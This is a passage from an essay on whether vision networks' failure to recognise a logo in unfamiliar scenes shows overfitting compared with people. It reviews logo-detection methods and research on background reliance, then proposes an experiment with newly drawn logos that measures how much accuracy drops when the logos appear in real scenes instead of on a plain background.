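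A mug's curve also distorts a logo. A logo 6 centimetres wide on a mug with a radius of 4 centimetres wraps around about 86 degrees of the mug. Seen from the front at a distance, details at its left and right edges look about 27% narrower than they would on a flat page. A program can allow for this if it knows or can estimate the mug's radius and position. A crumpled shirt is harder because every fold changes the pattern differently, although each small area is still nearly flat. Linking a logo to an object point by point, as Hawkins and colleagues propose, would suit that case.

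No such formula turns one chair into another. An office chair and a deckchair differ in shape, material and number of legs, so a system that has learned to recognise one must work out which properties a different chair would share. People who recognise a logo in a new scene are therefore doing an easier task than a network that fails to recognise a chair.

People are also good at the harder task. With enough time, they recognised household objects in unusual poses far better than the five vision networks that Ollikka and colleagues tested. This is better evidence than the logo example for a difference between people and models, because people and networks were tested on the same pictures and the objects belonged to ordinary categories. But it doesn't support premise 2, since adults have seen such objects from many sides.

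### How machines find logos

A standard logo detector needs many photographs of each logo in real scenes, with a box marked around the logo in each one. *Deep Learning Logo Detection with Data Expansion by Synthesising Context* (2016) describes a way to avoid most of this work by using a program to place 463 logos into varied scenes and record the boxes automatically. A detector could then train on many more logos than existing collections contained. The researchers evaluated the method on two collections, including a new one of ten popular logos photographed in everyday settings.

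This reduces the work of collecting pictures, but it does not reproduce what a person does in the logo argument, because the program gives the detector a large artificial sample of scenes for every logo. Success after such training shows that a network can learn to ignore surroundings when they vary enough, which fits the experiments on varied training pictures. If a network failed without this training, that would suggest it had been relying on surroundings or had seen too few pictures of the logo.

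Open-set retrieval is a closer test. The user supplies a picture of a logo that was absent from the training data, and the system searches other pictures for it. One common design first marks every region that looks like a logo of any kind. A network then turns each region into a list of numbers, and the system compares these lists with the one for the user's picture. Engineers train the system on other brands, so it learns what logos in general look like in scenes before it searches for a new one. Adults have also seen many other logos in scenes before they see a new one.

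Many older logo detectors were trained and tested on the same brands. Their scores measure how well a network recognises new photographs of logos for which it had many training examples, but not whether it can recognise a new logo from a single example.

Classifiers trained on ImageNet can also recognise objects in new surroundings. When Xiao and colleagues pasted objects onto backgrounds from random classes, the strongest ImageNet network still recognised most of them. The ability to recognise something apart from its background is therefore a matter of degree, but under premise 4, a model either has it or lacks it.

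Current vision-language models might do better, but we can't find out by testing them on famous logos, because the argument is about what a model can do with a symbol it has seen only once. Pictures of the Apple logo on laptops, shop fronts and T-shirts are all over the web, so a model may have seen it in more kinds of scene than any person has.

### What remains of the argument

A network can both lack an ability and have overfitted, but the conclusion treats these as alternatives. For example, a network might recognise a drink's logo only on red cans because it has learned to rely on the can. It then lacks the ability to recognise the logo on a blue shirt, and it has also overfitted in the loose sense.

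The argument is right that this is neither training-set nor test-set overfitting, since the network would still recognise the logo in new photographs of red cans. But the same is true of any shortcut, including the tank network's, regardless of what people can do.

After very little exposure to a new pattern, people can recognise it at other sizes and, judging by everyday experience, in surroundings where they have never seen it. The argument therefore still supports a weaker conclusion, that a model that can't do this after the same exposure is worse than people at applying earlier visual experience to something new. Textbook overfitting to the new pattern's training pictures would not fully describe that weakness. But the comparison doesn't show whether the weakness comes from the model's earlier training pictures or from the way it learns, or whether the newest models have it at all.

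### An experiment with invented logos

An experiment with new logos could control what people and models have seen. Designers could draw 200 logos after the models' training had ended, and check that nothing very similar was already on the web. They would pair each logo with another that differed in only one detail, such as the direction of a curve, so that colour alone would not identify it.

People and models would see one clean picture of each logo and its twin. The researchers would then print them on real mugs, walls and shirts and photograph each scene twice, once with the logo and once with the twin. For every photograph, the question would be which of the two it shows. A second set of photographs would show the same prints lying flat on a plain background. The cost of a new scene is then

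C = accuracy on the plain background − accuracy in the new scenes

Comparing C for people and models matters more than comparing their raw accuracy, because a model might be worse at seeing small details. The twins should be similar enough that neither people nor models score 100% on the plain background, since a perfect score could hide differences. With 1,000 independent answers and 85% accuracy, the margin of error on a score would be about 2.2 points. Answers about the same logo are not fully independent, so adding logos would help more than photographing the same ones in more scenes.

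To test premise 3, the researchers would also train several copies of one network on photographs of other logos in scenes. One copy might see 100 logos and another 10,000, with the same total number of photographs. No copy would see the test logos in a scene. If C fell to the human level as the number of other logos grew, ordinary sampling would be enough to produce the ability, so a person's success would not show that anything else was needed. If C levelled off well above the human level despite varied scenes, the argument would gain support, at least for that type of network.

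People would still have a lifetime of experience with mugs and shirts, so some test pictures should change the logos in a way that is new to everyone, such as by bending them under a rule that no real material follows. If people recognised these logos at once and the networks did not, past experience of printed patterns would be a less convincing explanation for the difference. People might still use what they know about other kinds of bending, so several unrelated rules would be better than one.

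The same experiment could include invented categories, such as families of symbols whose members share a structure but differ in their parts. People and models would see a few members of each family, then try to recognise new members in new scenes. If people did better than models on the families but not on the single logos, that would suggest that the important difference lies in learning categories, which the logo argument does not address.
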